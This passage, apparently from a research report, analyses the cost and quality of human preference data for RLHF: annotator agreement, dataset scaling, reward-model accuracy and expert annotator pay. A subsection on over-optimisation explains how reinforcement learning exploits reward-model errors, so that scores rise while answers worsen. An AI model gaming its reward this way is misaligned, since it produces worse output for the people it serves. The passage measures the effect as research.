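At each turn, Anthropic's annotators typed a message, read two replies and picked one, and the conversation continued from there. A typical conversation contained about four comparisons, so 162,000 comparisons represent roughly 40,000 conversations. The annotators' messages also served as the prompts, whereas OpenAI had got most of its prompts for InstructGPT from its customers.

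### Who judged, and how often they agreed

The projects also differed in how they instructed and checked annotators. Christiano and colleagues gave contractors one or two sentences of instructions before asking for hundreds or thousands of choices. Ziegler and colleagues gave Scale AI written instructions and 50 to 100 worked examples, and Scale tested freelancers by mixing in questions that its trusted annotators had agreed on.

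Ziegler and colleagues concluded that data quality was probably what limited their results. Stiennon and colleagues, who included several of the same people, responded by paying annotators by the hour, training them and discussing hard cases with them. Of the 21 annotators who answered a survey, 45% were American and 30% Filipino, and most had a degree.

Bai and colleagues screened workers more lightly. They began with US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and found that about 20 people produced roughly 80% of the data. They kept the workers whose conversations were varied and sophisticated, expecting that people who wrote well would also judge well, and did not filter anyone by agreement. They also used Upwork, where they could pay by the hour and so reward careful conversations more easily, but Mechanical Turk workers were much faster and supplied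 about 80% of the final datasets.

To compare agreement on pairs with agreement on sets of four, one can subtract the rate expected by chance from each, then divide by 100% minus that chance rate. For example, 46% agreement among four options becomes (46 − 25) / (100 − 25), or 28%.

| Data | Who is compared | Agreement | By chance | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, positive style | two annotators | 38% | 25% | 17% |
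| | annotator and researcher | 44% | 25% | 25% |
| | two researchers | 62% | 25% | 49% |
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | two annotators | 46% | 25% | 28% |
| | annotator and researcher | 38% | 25% | 17% |
| | two researchers | 61% | 25% | 48% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | two annotators | 72% | 50% | 44% |
| | annotator and researcher | 73% | 50% | 46% |
| InstructGPT | two annotators | 73% | 50% | 46% |
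| Bai and colleagues | annotator and researcher | 63% | 50% | 26% |

(The main text of Ziegler and colleagues' paper gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between researchers and annotators. The table in their appendix gives those figures for pairs of annotators, and is probably right because it lists all three kinds of agreement separately with margins of error.)

After correction, Anthropic's 63% is closer to the troubled labels of 2019 than to the labels behind InstructGPT. This was partly by choice. Bai and colleagues mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that a large and varied dataset would be as good value as a smaller one with more checking. They also didn't expect workers to verify facts, and workers often preferred replies with broken web links.

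The 63% may be somewhat too low, however. It comes from about 320 comparisons that seem to have been unusually hard, since the reward model was several percentage points less accurate on them than on the full test set. The correction for chance can't account for this.

### Turning the counts into a common unit

One option is to count pairs. Someone who picks the best of four answers prefers it to each of the other three, so the 60,000 choices behind one of Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation models imply 180,000 pairs. That is more than the 162,000 in Anthropic's dataset three years later, although the number of choices is less than half as large. InstructGPT has at least 199,242 pairs before removing ties. Counting pairs therefore moves it from near the bottom of the table to second place among the projects that collected comparisons.

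Breaking a choice among four answers into pairs assumes that the odds between any two do not depend on the other options. This is Luce's choice axiom, and the formula Ziegler and colleagues used to train their reward models relies on it. In the usual counterexample, a near-copy of one option is added and takes votes mostly from the original, which changes the original's odds against the other options.

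In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in chatbots. When language models chose among three answers, a near-copy took votes mostly from the answer it resembled. Across prompts, the odds shifted enough to turn an even contest into about 52.5% to 47.5%. They also analysed 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare two chatbots' answers. Votes between two versions of the same model were more lopsided than a single score per model predicts. Where the scores implied a 70% chance of winning, the better version would win about 76% of the time.

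Ziegler and colleagues' four answers usually came from the same model, so they may have been near-copies in this sense. But Bakshi and colleagues studied scores for whole models, and only hypothesize that their result extends to reward models, which score single answers. If the shift is as small as in their test with three answers, it is a minor problem compared with the annotators' frequent disagreement.

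To account for disagreement in the conversion, we can again make the simple assumption that each pair has a right answer and everyone is equally likely to pick it. The 73% agreement with researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' training data then implies that a label is right 84% of the time and carries about 0.36 bits of information. At Anthropic's 63%, a label is right about 75% of the time and carries 0.20 bits. Anthropic had 2.5 times as many comparisons but, by this estimate, only about 1.35 times as much information. The tasks were very different, so this is a rough guide at best.

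Christiano and colleagues could measure the loss from human error more directly because Atari games have scores. They compared human labels with artificial ones from a program that always preferred the clip with more points. On most games, 5,500 human labels worked as well as the same number of artificial ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 artificial ones, or 40% fewer. In the driving game, human labels worked better than artificial ones because people rewarded any progress towards passing another car.

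Hours of work are a more useful measure of cost than pairs or bits. Christiano and colleagues needed at most about five hours for the 5,500 judgements on a game. At two minutes each, 5,500 of Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons would take over 180 hours. Human work therefore grew faster than the number of comparisons between 2017 and 2023, because later annotators read text, often long conversations, while the first ones watched two clips.

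### Datasets with few new judgements

Demonstrations are a separate expense, and projects differed in how many they needed. Meta collected 27,540 for Llama 2. WebGPT used about 6,000, because training on ordinary text doesn't teach a model the commands for operating a browser, so it needs examples of people using them. Bai and colleagues bought none for their assistant. They started by training a model to behave without a prompt as it did when given a prompt containing examples of good conversations.

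FLAN and T0, the two public collections that OpenAI compared with its own demonstrations, avoided most of this work by reusing older datasets. FLAN, from Google, drew on more than 60 existing datasets for tasks such as translation and judging whether a review is positive. Researchers wrote templates that turned each entry into an instruction and an answer. T0, from a large research collaboration, used the same approach. A single template can produce thousands of examples, so the amount of new human writing was tiny compared with the collections. In many cases the answers still came from human work, but that work had already been done for earlier projects.

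LIMA, which Meta and several universities released in 2023, had a training set of only 1,000 prompts and answers, and used no comparisons or reinforcement learning. The researchers took 750 of the examples from online forums and similar sites and wrote most of the rest themselves. Selecting examples for quality and variety also took skilled people's time, which the count of 1,000 doesn't reflect.

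Neither approach produces comparisons for a reward model to learn from. Nakano and colleagues wanted comparisons because they thought imitation alone was unlikely to take a model far beyond the people it copied. Annotators preferred the team's best model's answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. This is modest evidence for comparisons, since a model can also beat its demonstrators by making fewer careless mistakes. A fairer test would spend the same amount on demonstrations as on comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues considered such a test for summaries but found it prohibitively expensive.

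## How many comparisons are enough?

About 5,000 human judgements were enough to change a language model's style in an early test, and tens of thousands have been enough to train good summarisers and assistants. Accuracy keeps rising with more data, but each further gain of the same size takes about twice as much. The source of the data and the care taken over it often matter more than the amount.

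### Why a small dataset can work

A reward model starts with most of the knowledge it needs. Ziegler and colleagues built theirs from GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, already trained on a large body of web text. They added one layer, the only part that started with random values, to turn the 1,280 numbers GPT-2 uses to represent a text into a single score. The model had already learned what cheerful writing looks like, so the comparisons only had to teach it to score such writing highly.

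The policy also has a head start, because it can already write both cheerful and gloomy sentences, and training makes the cheerful ones more likely. If this explanation is right, comparisons should help little when the model lacks the underlying ability.

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) found something close to that. They trained reward models on about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, using readers' votes as the preferences. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did not improve on any of six tests with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding problems. The largest, with 72 billion, improved steadily on all six. Pairs from the mathematics board alone worked about as well on general preference tests as pairs from the whole network, which means much of what the models learned was not specific to a subject.

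Ziegler and colleagues tested how little data a simple task needs by varying the number of human choices in their story-continuation task, which asked for either a positive or a vividly descriptive style. With 5,000 choices, judges preferred the trained model to the original on 88% of excerpts for positive style and 86% for descriptive style. Quadrupling the data barely helped:

| Style | Share won with 5,000 choices | Share won with 20,000 choices |
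|---|---|---|
| Positive | 48% | 52% |
| Descriptive | 47% | 53% |

Each row covers 1,024 excerpts, so chance alone could move the result by about three points either way. Differences between training runs could move it further. Results clearly worsened only below 5,000 choices.

The results for summarization were much less orderly. On Reddit posts, the model trained on 60,000 labels beat the 15,000-label model in 79% of cases but lost to the 30,000-label model in 60%. On news articles, it beat the 30,000-label model and narrowly lost to the 15,000-label model. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that noise caused these mixed results. They also reported that scores on ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary, clearly improved with more data on both tasks. Their figures support this for Reddit, but on news the 15,000-label model had the highest ROUGE score.

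Reward models also need a minimum number of comparisons to learn much at all. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that models of every size did little better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Human labels would have been too expensive for an experiment of this size, so the team used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model to label the comparisons and trained smaller reward models on its choices. Larger models needed about as many comparisons as smaller ones to beat guessing, though the team had seen larger models need fewer in other internal work and thought this result might be specific to the set-up.

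Training for one pass over four times as many comparisons gave a substantially better result than one pass over the original dataset, while four passes over the original dataset gave no improvement.

### What another doubling buys

Stiennon and colleagues measured more directly how much additional human data helps. They trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 of their summary comparisons. They measured accuracy as the share of new comparisons in which the reward model gave the higher score to the summary the annotator chose. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of the model's size raised it by about 1.8.

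Steady gains per doubling become expensive quickly. Suppose that a project has 64,000 comparisons, that each doubling adds one point, and that a comparison costs $1.50, as in the earlier example:

| Comparisons | Cost of the added labels | Added accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 64,000 to 128,000 | $96,000 | 1 point |
| 128,000 to 256,000 | $192,000 | 1 point |
| 256,000 to 512,000 | $384,000 | 1 point |
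| 512,000 to 1,024,000 | $768,000 | 1 point |

Going from 64,000 to about a million comparisons therefore adds four points and raises the total cost 16-fold, from $96,000 to $1.54 million. The last point costs eight times as much as the first, even though the price per label stays the same.

Accuracy rises by 1.8 points with each doubling of the reward model's size, so a model a little under five times as large would give the same four points. That would take more computing but no more labels, which helps explain why a lab might stop buying comparisons while accuracy is still rising. Both calculations extend the trend well beyond the data Stiennon and colleagues tested, and accuracy may stop rising sooner because annotators disagree with each other.

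### More data lets training go further

Besides improving accuracy on new comparisons, another reason to buy data is to limit over-optimisation, where training past a certain point raises the reward model's scores while the answers get worse. This happens because reinforcement learning searches for answers with high scores, and some score highly because the reward model is wrong about them.

Stiennon and colleagues trained summarization models against an early reward model and had people judge the summaries. Light training improved the summaries, but further training made them worse. Eventually, the reward model tended to give higher scores to the summaries people liked less.

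Gao and colleagues could measure the effect precisely because their artificial judge could score every answer. In part of the experiment they used best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward-model score. The true gain, according to the judge, followed this curve:

R = d(α − βd)

Here d, the square root of a statistical measure called KL divergence, measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the original model's usual answers. The coefficient α sets how quickly answers improve at first, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain as d grows. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). If β halves and α stays the same, d can grow twice as large before answers start to get worse, and the maximum gain doubles.

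More comparisons produced higher true scores and less over-optimisation, but Gao and colleagues found no simple rule linking the amount of data to α and β. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proposed one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, arguing that the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, as long as training is allowed to move the policy far enough.

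Their argument treats training as a search for the best answer in a fixed set. A dataset of M comparisons contains at most 2M different answers, and only some are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other answer, so the policy can do no better than pick the best relevant one. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 100 random answers is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of 10,000 is about 3.9. Having 100 times as many answers therefore increases the best one's margin above average by only about half.

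If every answer were relevant to every prompt, going from 64,000 to 1,024,000 comparisons would raise the theoretical limit by about 11%. If only one answer in a thousand were relevant, the increase would be about 25%. A larger dataset therefore helps more when prompts are so varied that few answers are relevant to each one.

To test the square-root rule, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. For their smallest model, the rule explained 99.2% of the variation in the best result. A logarithm, which gives the same gain for every doubling of the data, explained 99.0%, and a straight line explained only 57.1%. The square root and the logarithm are too close to tell apart on that model, but the square root fitted the larger models better. If the square root is right, each doubling adds slightly less than the one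 before. They have not tested the rule with human preferences.

The same work implies that policy training should increase with the amount of preference data. A policy trained heavily against a reward model built from few comparisons learns to exploit that model's errors, while training lightly when there are many comparisons wastes some of the information in the labels.

### Why disagreement limits measured accuracy

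Even a perfect reward model would not match all of its test labels, because annotators disagree and make mistakes. The rate at which annotators agree gives a rough estimate of the highest score a model could reach. If every pair has a right answer, 72% agreement implies, as before, that about 83% of labels are right, so a perfect reward model would score about 83%.

The limit could be lower. Suppose instead that everyone agrees on 44% of pairs and that the rest are toss-ups. Two annotators would still agree 72% of the time (44% plus half of 56%), but no reward model could do better than chance on the toss-ups, so none could score above 72%. An agreement rate of 72% is therefore compatible with a limit anywhere from 72% to 83%.

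Stiennon and colleagues' 6.7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on all their data, was already approaching the accuracy of a single human. If most of the remaining disagreement concerned toss-ups, the four extra points in the million-comparison example might be unreachable with any amount of data. If it came from random labeling mistakes, the model could still improve, and measured gains would understate the real ones. At 83% label accuracy, a measured gain of 1.1 points corresponds to a real gain of about 1.7 points in choosing the right answer.

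The limit on measured accuracy does not cap the quality of the policy. Random mistakes in thousands of labels partly cancel out, so a reward model can learn a more reliable standard than any one annotator applies. Mistakes on close comparisons also do little harm, because the two answers are about equally good. After adjusting for length, judges preferred summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' largest policy to human-written ones about 65% of the time.

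Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of noise by randomly changing labels, more often on close pairs, until 33.6% of them differed from the judge's true preference. Even a perfect reward model could match only 66.4% of these labels. The best achievable result still rose with more data in much the same pattern as before, though the fit was slightly looser.

Collecting more labels does not correct errors that annotators share. Ziegler and colleagues' annotators often rewarded copied text, and the news summariser trained on 60,000 of their labels copied whole sentences 98% of the time. Annotators preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones for 84% of articles, but they preferred an article's first three sentences to the model's summary 60% of the time. Buying more labels from the same people under the same instructions would probably have taught the model to copy more reliably.

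### Ten thousand careful pairs or millions of rough ones

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) shows that a small dataset can train a strong reward model. Researchers at NVIDIA collected two answers to each of 10,681 prompts and had annotators rate every answer for helpfulness, correctness and three other qualities. A reward model built on Llama 3 70B and trained on this data scored 88.8% on the main part of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The same base model scored 73.9% when trained on Anthropic's much larger dataset and 79.1% when trained on OpenAssistant's.

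Those ten thousand pairs required far more than ten thousand annotations. At least three people rated each answer, and the team and its supplier discarded about half of the annotations. If three annotations remain for each of the 21,362 answers, the dataset contains about 64,000, and annotators must have produced about 128,000, or around 12 for every pair in the finished dataset.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of careful labelling, because HelpSteer2's answers came from stronger models than those used for the older datasets, and its ratings give more detail than a choice between two answers. On RewardBench's optional section, which is drawn from older preference datasets, the HelpSteer2 model scored 66.5%, while the model trained on Anthropic's data scored 68.8%.

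WorldPM includes a broader comparison. The team trained a 72-billion-parameter model separately on about 7,000 pairs from HelpSteer2, 100,000 from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, and 800,000 from a collection called RLHFlow. They also trained a model on the 15 million StackExchange pairs first and then on HelpSteer2. The table gives the percentage of test pairs each model judged correctly, after an adjustment for length and formatting:

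| Test | 7,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs | 800,000 pairs | StackExchange, then 7,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices by Chatbot Arena users | 64.8 | 65.1 | 68.1 | 66.7 |
| Mathematics | 72.8 | 73.7 | 87.8 | 77.7 |
| Difficult knowledge questions | 70.2 | 72.4 | 79.0 | 75.0 |
| Subtly flawed answers | 84.9 | 84.5 | 84.2 | 87.3 |
| Harmlessness | 69.4 | 69.6 | 60.5 | 70.3 |

The small dataset matched the large ones at spotting subtly flawed answers and beat the largest on harmlessness. It fell well behind in mathematics and knowledge. Training first on StackExchange closed part of that gap without new paid labels. The three datasets differ in prompts and judges as well as size, so the table can't show how much of each difference is due to size.

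The source of the votes made a large difference even when the number of pairs was the same. Reward models trained on 800,000 pairs from a single site scored 84.4% on RewardBench with StackExchange data, 77.0% with Reddit data and 69.0% with Quora data.

More StackExchange data steadily improved WorldPM's ability to catch flawed answers, but not its predictions of subjective preferences. Style seems to be part of the reason. Early in training, the models relied heavily on length, with 82% accuracy when voters had chosen the longer answer and 57% when they had chosen the shorter. More data weakened this reliance, which lowered the models' scores on tests whose judges liked long answers. When the 72-billion-parameter reward model chose among a chatbot's answers, results on one such test peaked after 600,000 pairs. Results on another test, whose instructions asked for concise answers, kept improving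 up to about 10 million pairs.

For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered an even larger pool of 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources. People checked a small part of the data, and language models used their decisions as examples when judging more of it. Reward models then helped filter the rest, leaving 26 million pairs. In an experiment on an earlier version of the pool, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs to the initial data did not improve the reward model, but performance kept rising as filtered pairs were added. About 290,000 filtered pairs were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to outperform the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion.

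More data did help with subjective preferences here. The finished 8-billion-parameter model predicted 77.3% of Chatbot Arena users' choices, compared with 62.2% for its predecessor. The pool consisted of existing preference datasets, which probably resemble those choices more closely than StackExchange votes do.

Human checking contributed more than automatic filtering in the first round. Filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points over the initial model, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues varied how people did the checking:

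| What annotators had | Gain over the initial model |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 0.4 points |
| Notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 1.1 points |
| Those notes, plus search engines and AI tools under a strict procedure | 3.2 points |

The three groups of pairs differed by up to 0.6 points before the test, so the first gain may be due to chance. The last gain is much larger, but its annotators had to look up facts and have code run before they chose, which takes much longer than reading two answers and picking one.

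## Why does a comparison cost more when it needs an expert?

Experts charge more per hour, and the answers they judge usually take longer to check. These two effects multiply, so the wages for one comparison can rise from a few cents to tens of dollars. Buyers also have to find and test the experts, and they often ask several of them about the same pair of answers.

### Pay multiplied by time

In wages alone, with one annotator and one comparison per task, a choice between two video clips costs about 1.7 cents (15 × 4/3,600 dollars) if the annotator earns $15 an hour and takes 4 seconds. If an expert who earns $111 an hour needs 30 minutes to judge two technical answers, that comparison costs $55.50, or about 3,300 times as much. Most of the increase comes from time, because the expert's hourly pay is 7.4 times as high but the comparison takes 450 times as long.

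Most of that 450-fold increase in time comes from comparing text instead of clips, rather than from expertise. A generalist who takes four minutes to judge two pieces of text already needs 60 times as long as someone choosing between clips. An expert takes 7.5 times as long as that generalist and earns 7.4 times as much per hour, so time and pay contribute about equally to raising the wages for one comparison from $1.00 to $55.50.

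### What experts charge

Rates vary widely by profession. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report from October 2026 on what recruiters were advertising. The table applies those rates to a short and a long judgement, with the $15 generalist for comparison:

| Annotator | Hourly rate | 4-minute judgement | 30-minute judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist (assumed) | $15 | $1.00 | $7.50 |
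| Software engineer | up to $120 | $8.00 | $60.00 |
| Condensed matter physicist | $170 | $11.33 | $85.00 |
| Civil rights attorney | up to $400 | $26.67 | $200.00 |

The headline's claim that labs pay lawyers $400 is based on an advertised rate, which the article's summary gives as "up to" $400. An advertised maximum is a poor guide to average pay and doesn't show how many hours of work are available at that rate. Labs may also pay more than the expert receives, because platforms such as Mercor, which recruit specialists and place them with labs, have to cover their own costs.

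Expert annotators aren't always paid an American professional's rate. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 comparisons that NVIDIA collected as a successor to HelpSteer2. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science and mathematics answers, and experience as software engineers to judge code. Scale AI, which supplied both groups, sets pay according to the project, the skills it requires and the local cost of living.

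Location therefore affects the cost, and it differed sharply between the groups. About 59% of the science annotators were in the United States and 17% in Britain, almost the same as for general questions. Only 25% of the code annotators were in the United States, while 20% were in India and 15% in Egypt. NVIDIA published no pay figures, but some of the code annotators may well have cost less per hour than an American generalist.

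The dataset also left out some of the most expensive professional fields. Its guidelines required annotators to skip any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, so it can't be used to estimate what a comparison by a doctor or lawyer costs.

Annotators may also spend unpaid time looking for work, which an hourly rate doesn't cover. The company Translated, which supplied NVIDIA's multilingual annotators, limits new sign-ups and matches people with jobs partly to reduce this unpaid time. If an engineer paid $120 an hour spends one unpaid hour searching for every three hours of paid work, they earn $90 an hour overall. The lab still pays $120 for each hour of judging, so the comparison costs the same.

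The supply of annotators is growing, which could hold pay down. According to PYMNTS, experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work, and data annotator ranks fourth on LinkedIn's list of the fastest-growing jobs in the United States.

### Long material is expensive without experts too

A task can be costly to judge because it needs specialist knowledge or because there is a lot to read. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) faced the second problem in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, where they trained GPT-3 to summarise whole books, mostly novels. Their annotators were fluent English speakers, paid by the hour, who took over 12 hours on average to read a book and more than another hour to summarise it. At $15 an hour, the reading alone would cost $180, nearly as much as half an hour of the attorney's time at the advertised maximum.

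The team avoided most of this reading by splitting the task. A program cut each book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens, and the model summarised each one. The program then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, the model summarised each group, and the process repeated until one summary covered the book. Annotators judged one step at a time and read only the text the model had received for that step.

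Summarizing a whole book took more than 50 times as long as one of these smaller tasks. The team estimated that the human time needed for 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons on the smaller tasks would have been enough to summarize at most 2,000 whole books.

Wu and colleagues also timed the work on individual passages. An annotator needed about 2.5 minutes to read a passage, then 4 minutes to write a summary or 1.5 minutes to compare two. Including reading, a single comparison therefore took 4 minutes, about 40% less time than the 6.5 minutes for a demonstration.

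Annotators saved more time when they made three comparisons after reading a passage once. Dividing the 2.5 minutes by three and adding 1.5 gives 2.3 minutes per comparison, but the measured time was only 1.8. One reason may be that annotators usually compared all three pairs from a set of three summaries, so they had fewer summaries to read. At that speed, comparisons were more than three times as fast to collect as demonstrations, although the overlapping pairs carried less information than three separate ones.

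Faster labels are only a bargain if they teach the model enough. To test this, the team trained 6-billion-parameter models on different mixtures. The hours below apply the measured times to each:

| Training data | Human time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 demonstrations | 1,083 hours | baseline |
| 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons | 692 hours | about the same |
| 20,000 demonstrations | 2,167 hours | baseline |
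| 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons | 1,383 hours | significantly better |

The mixture took 36% less work at both sizes, matching the quality at the smaller size and exceeding it at the larger one. Once a project had between 10,000 and 20,000 demonstrations, collecting comparisons was far more efficient than collecting more demonstrations. This is striking because a demonstration can carry thousands of bits of information, while a comparison carries less than one.

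When a book is split into passages, a judge who sees only one passage can miss mistakes that a reader of the whole book would catch. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand. The model, which saw only that passage, summarised this as a proposal of marriage, but the wider chapter makes clear that it is an invitation to dance. Errors also built up as the model summarised its own summaries, and annotators agreed with each other less when the text they worked from was less coherent.

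Splitting also does little to reduce the need for expertise. It helped with novels because anyone fluent in English can judge a summary of a short passage, but only someone who understands the physics can judge even a short extract from a physics derivation.

### Checking mathematics line by line

For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI collected a large set of human judgements on solutions that a version of GPT-4 had written to competition-style maths problems. Annotators marked each step as correct, wrong or neutral, using neutral for steps that were, for example, valid but misleading. They rated single steps rather than comparing answers, but an expert has to do similar work before choosing between two technical answers.

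The project that produced the PRM800K dataset collected 1,085,590 marks on 101,599 solutions, or nearly 11 per solution. It kept about 800,000 marks on 75,000 solutions after removing marks used for quality checks and steps that annotators couldn't complete. Removing about a quarter of the marks raised the cost of each remaining one by about 36%.

Lightman and colleagues don't report how long the work took, but small differences in time are expensive at this scale because each additional minute per solution adds almost 1,700 hours to the project.

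The team found ways to cut this time. At first, annotators judged alternative versions of each step and could write their own if all were wrong, so they often had to follow long, dull solutions that made little progress. The team soon switched to complete solutions and ended each task at the first wrong step. It also gave annotators the correct final answer, which could help them clear up their misunderstandings. An expert judging a research proposal or a legal argument usually has no correct answer to check against.

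The researchers also focused annotators' time on solutions that reached the wrong answer but that the current reward model rated highly, because the model had to be wrong about at least one step in each. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions this way was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing at random. That experiment used labels from a large reward model because human labels would have cost too much. People probably take longer to find convincing mistakes, but the method still saves money if these solutions take less than 2.6 times as long to check as random ones.

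The reward model trained on these human marks picked correct solutions to 78.2% of 500 test problems. On more than 200 questions from recent school science exams and mathematics contests, it reached 72.9%, while a reward model trained only on automatic checks of final answers reached 63.8%, even with a training set about ten times as large. Later researchers wanted the same benefit without paying for human marks. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes the reliance on human marks or known answers as the main obstacle to larger datasets of this kind.

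### Recruitment and second opinions

Finding suitable people costs money before anyone compares a pair of responses. For PRM800K, candidates had to mark 30 test questions, and the team admitted only those who agreed with the researchers' marks at least 75% of the time. The team then mixed 10 to 20 further test problems into each round of work, removed annotators whose work fell too far in quality, and wrote training material about common mistakes.

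The cost per comparison depends on how much work each person does after passing screening. InstructGPT's 40 or so contractors ranked answers to about 1,280 prompts each on average. NVIDIA's project needed over 6,400 annotators, with three to five people judging each pair. Each person made only about 19 to 32 judgements on the pairs it kept, so the cost of finding and training them was spread over far fewer judgements.

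To see how these costs combine, start with the $1.50 comparison from the earlier example. It assumed $15 an hour, four minutes, one annotator, 20 cents for screening and review, and one comparison in five discarded. Now change one term at a time. For the last row, assume that recruiting and training an expert costs $300 and that each expert makes 25 judgements, which adds $12 per judgement in place of the 20 cents per task:

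| Change | Cost per usable comparison | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist, as before | $1.50 | |
| Pay rises to $111 an hour | $9.50 | 6.3 times |
| Time rises to 30 minutes | $69.63 | 7.3 times |
| Three experts judge each pair | $208.38 | 3.0 times |
| Recruitment and training cost $12 per judgement | $253.13 | 1.2 times |

If each expert made 1,000 judgements instead of 25, recruitment would add less than a dollar and the total would be about $209. Keeping experts on a project therefore saves money, but less than asking one expert, rather than three, to judge each pair.

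Having an expert make several comparisons on the same prompt would also lower the cost of each. If the expert spends 20 of the 30 minutes understanding the prompt and looking up facts, and 10 comparing the responses, three comparisons would take 50 minutes instead of 90. Each would cost about $161 instead of $253, though the pairs would overlap, as InstructGPT's did.

Experts also do more than pick the better answer. NVIDIA's guidelines asked annotators to rate both answers on five scales, write up to ten sentences justifying each answer's helpfulness rating, and briefly explain their choice. Annotators could check facts with a search engine but could not use AI tools. Each pair, including the conversation and both answers, averaged about 6,000 characters, 64% more than in HelpSteer2. Pairs in the code section averaged about 7,500 characters. Science pairs were no longer than general ones,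 so any extra time spent on them would have gone to checking rather than reading.

### Do experts give better labels?

An expert's label is worth the higher price only if generalists do much worse. Suppose an expert picks the better answer 90% of the time and costs 7.4 times as much as a generalist who spends the same time on it. If generalists are right 75% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote of five is also right about 90% of the time and costs less than the expert. If they are right only 60% of the time, matching the expert takes about 40 of them, so the expert is much cheaper.

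Taking a majority doesn't help when everyone makes the same mistake. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found that crowdworkers tended to rate supportive messages higher than trained experts did, with higher average ratings on 18 of 21 qualities. Their agreement with the experts, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.1 to 0.63, with a median of 0.33. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

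It is harder to say whether the crowd was wrong. The experts had learned particular theories of empathic communication, and low agreement shows that other people don't apply those standards. The experts' view should count for more if the aim is to follow clinical guidance, but the crowdworkers' ratings may be a better guide to which messages ordinary people find comforting.

Experts don't always agree among themselves either. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts and a group of lay raters scored 60 examples of emotional support on three factors:

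| Factor | Two experts | Lay average and expert average |
|---|---|---|
| Soothe | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Reframe | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Endorse | 0.40 | 0.41 |

The experts agreed with each other more than with the lay raters on two factors, even though averaging several people's scores usually raises agreement. On Endorse, they agreed with each other no more than with the lay raters. These figures are uncertain because they come from only 60 examples, and the experts' true agreement on Endorse could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64.

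Even insiders find it difficult to make broad judgements about their community's standards. In *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (2026), three domain experts from each of four communities judged responses for qualities such as relevance and authenticity, and agreed only moderately.

After filtering, agreement was about equally high among NVIDIA's specialists and generalists, with weighted kappas of 0.894 for science, 0.897 for code and 0.896 for general questions, where annotators needed no special qualification. The filtering inflated all three figures, because Wang and colleagues kept only the three most similar judgements of each pair and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. The figures therefore don't show whether specialists agreed more than generalists before filtering.

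Annotators without professional expertise can also agree at high rates. In the book project, two annotators read each of 40 new books and then rated summaries of it. They agreed on which of the model's summaries were better nearly 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Stiennon and colleagues' summaries of Reddit posts. The book summaries may have differed more in quality, which would make them easier to rank, but reading the whole book surely helped.

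A more direct test is to train reward models on specialists' and generalists' labels and see which predict better. Wang and colleagues did this with each section of their data. RM-Bench and JudgeBench are two standard tests of whether a reward model can recognise the better answer:

| Training data | Pairs | RM-Bench, overall | RM-Bench, code | JudgeBench, overall | JudgeBench, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
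| General | 18,638 | 77.1% | 63.1% | 69.7% | 59.5% |
| Science and mathematics | 4,918 | 78.4% | 68.5% | 68.9% | 66.7% |
| Code | 8,857 | 73.5% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 54.8% |

The science specialists' labels did about as well overall as nearly four times as many general labels. On these results, a lab could pay up to 3.8 times as much per science label without spending more for similar performance. This estimate is generous because the prompts differed as well as the annotators, and a smaller set of general labels might have done nearly as well.

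The code specialists' labels gave the worst result on JudgeBench's coding questions. Scores on these questions move in steps of about 2.4 points, which suggests that there are only about 42 of them, so the gap between code and general labels may be just two questions. Wang and colleagues suggest that the labels also did poorly because both tests reward only working code, while the guidelines told the engineers to consider comments and coding style as well. If so, the engineers' labels may have been good for a different goal, and paying for more expertise would not have raised the score.

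Labs also have to know which expert to ask. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, studied this with four simulated teachers, each reliable in a different area. They added a number β to the Bradley-Terry formula to represent a teacher's expertise on a given pair:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B)))

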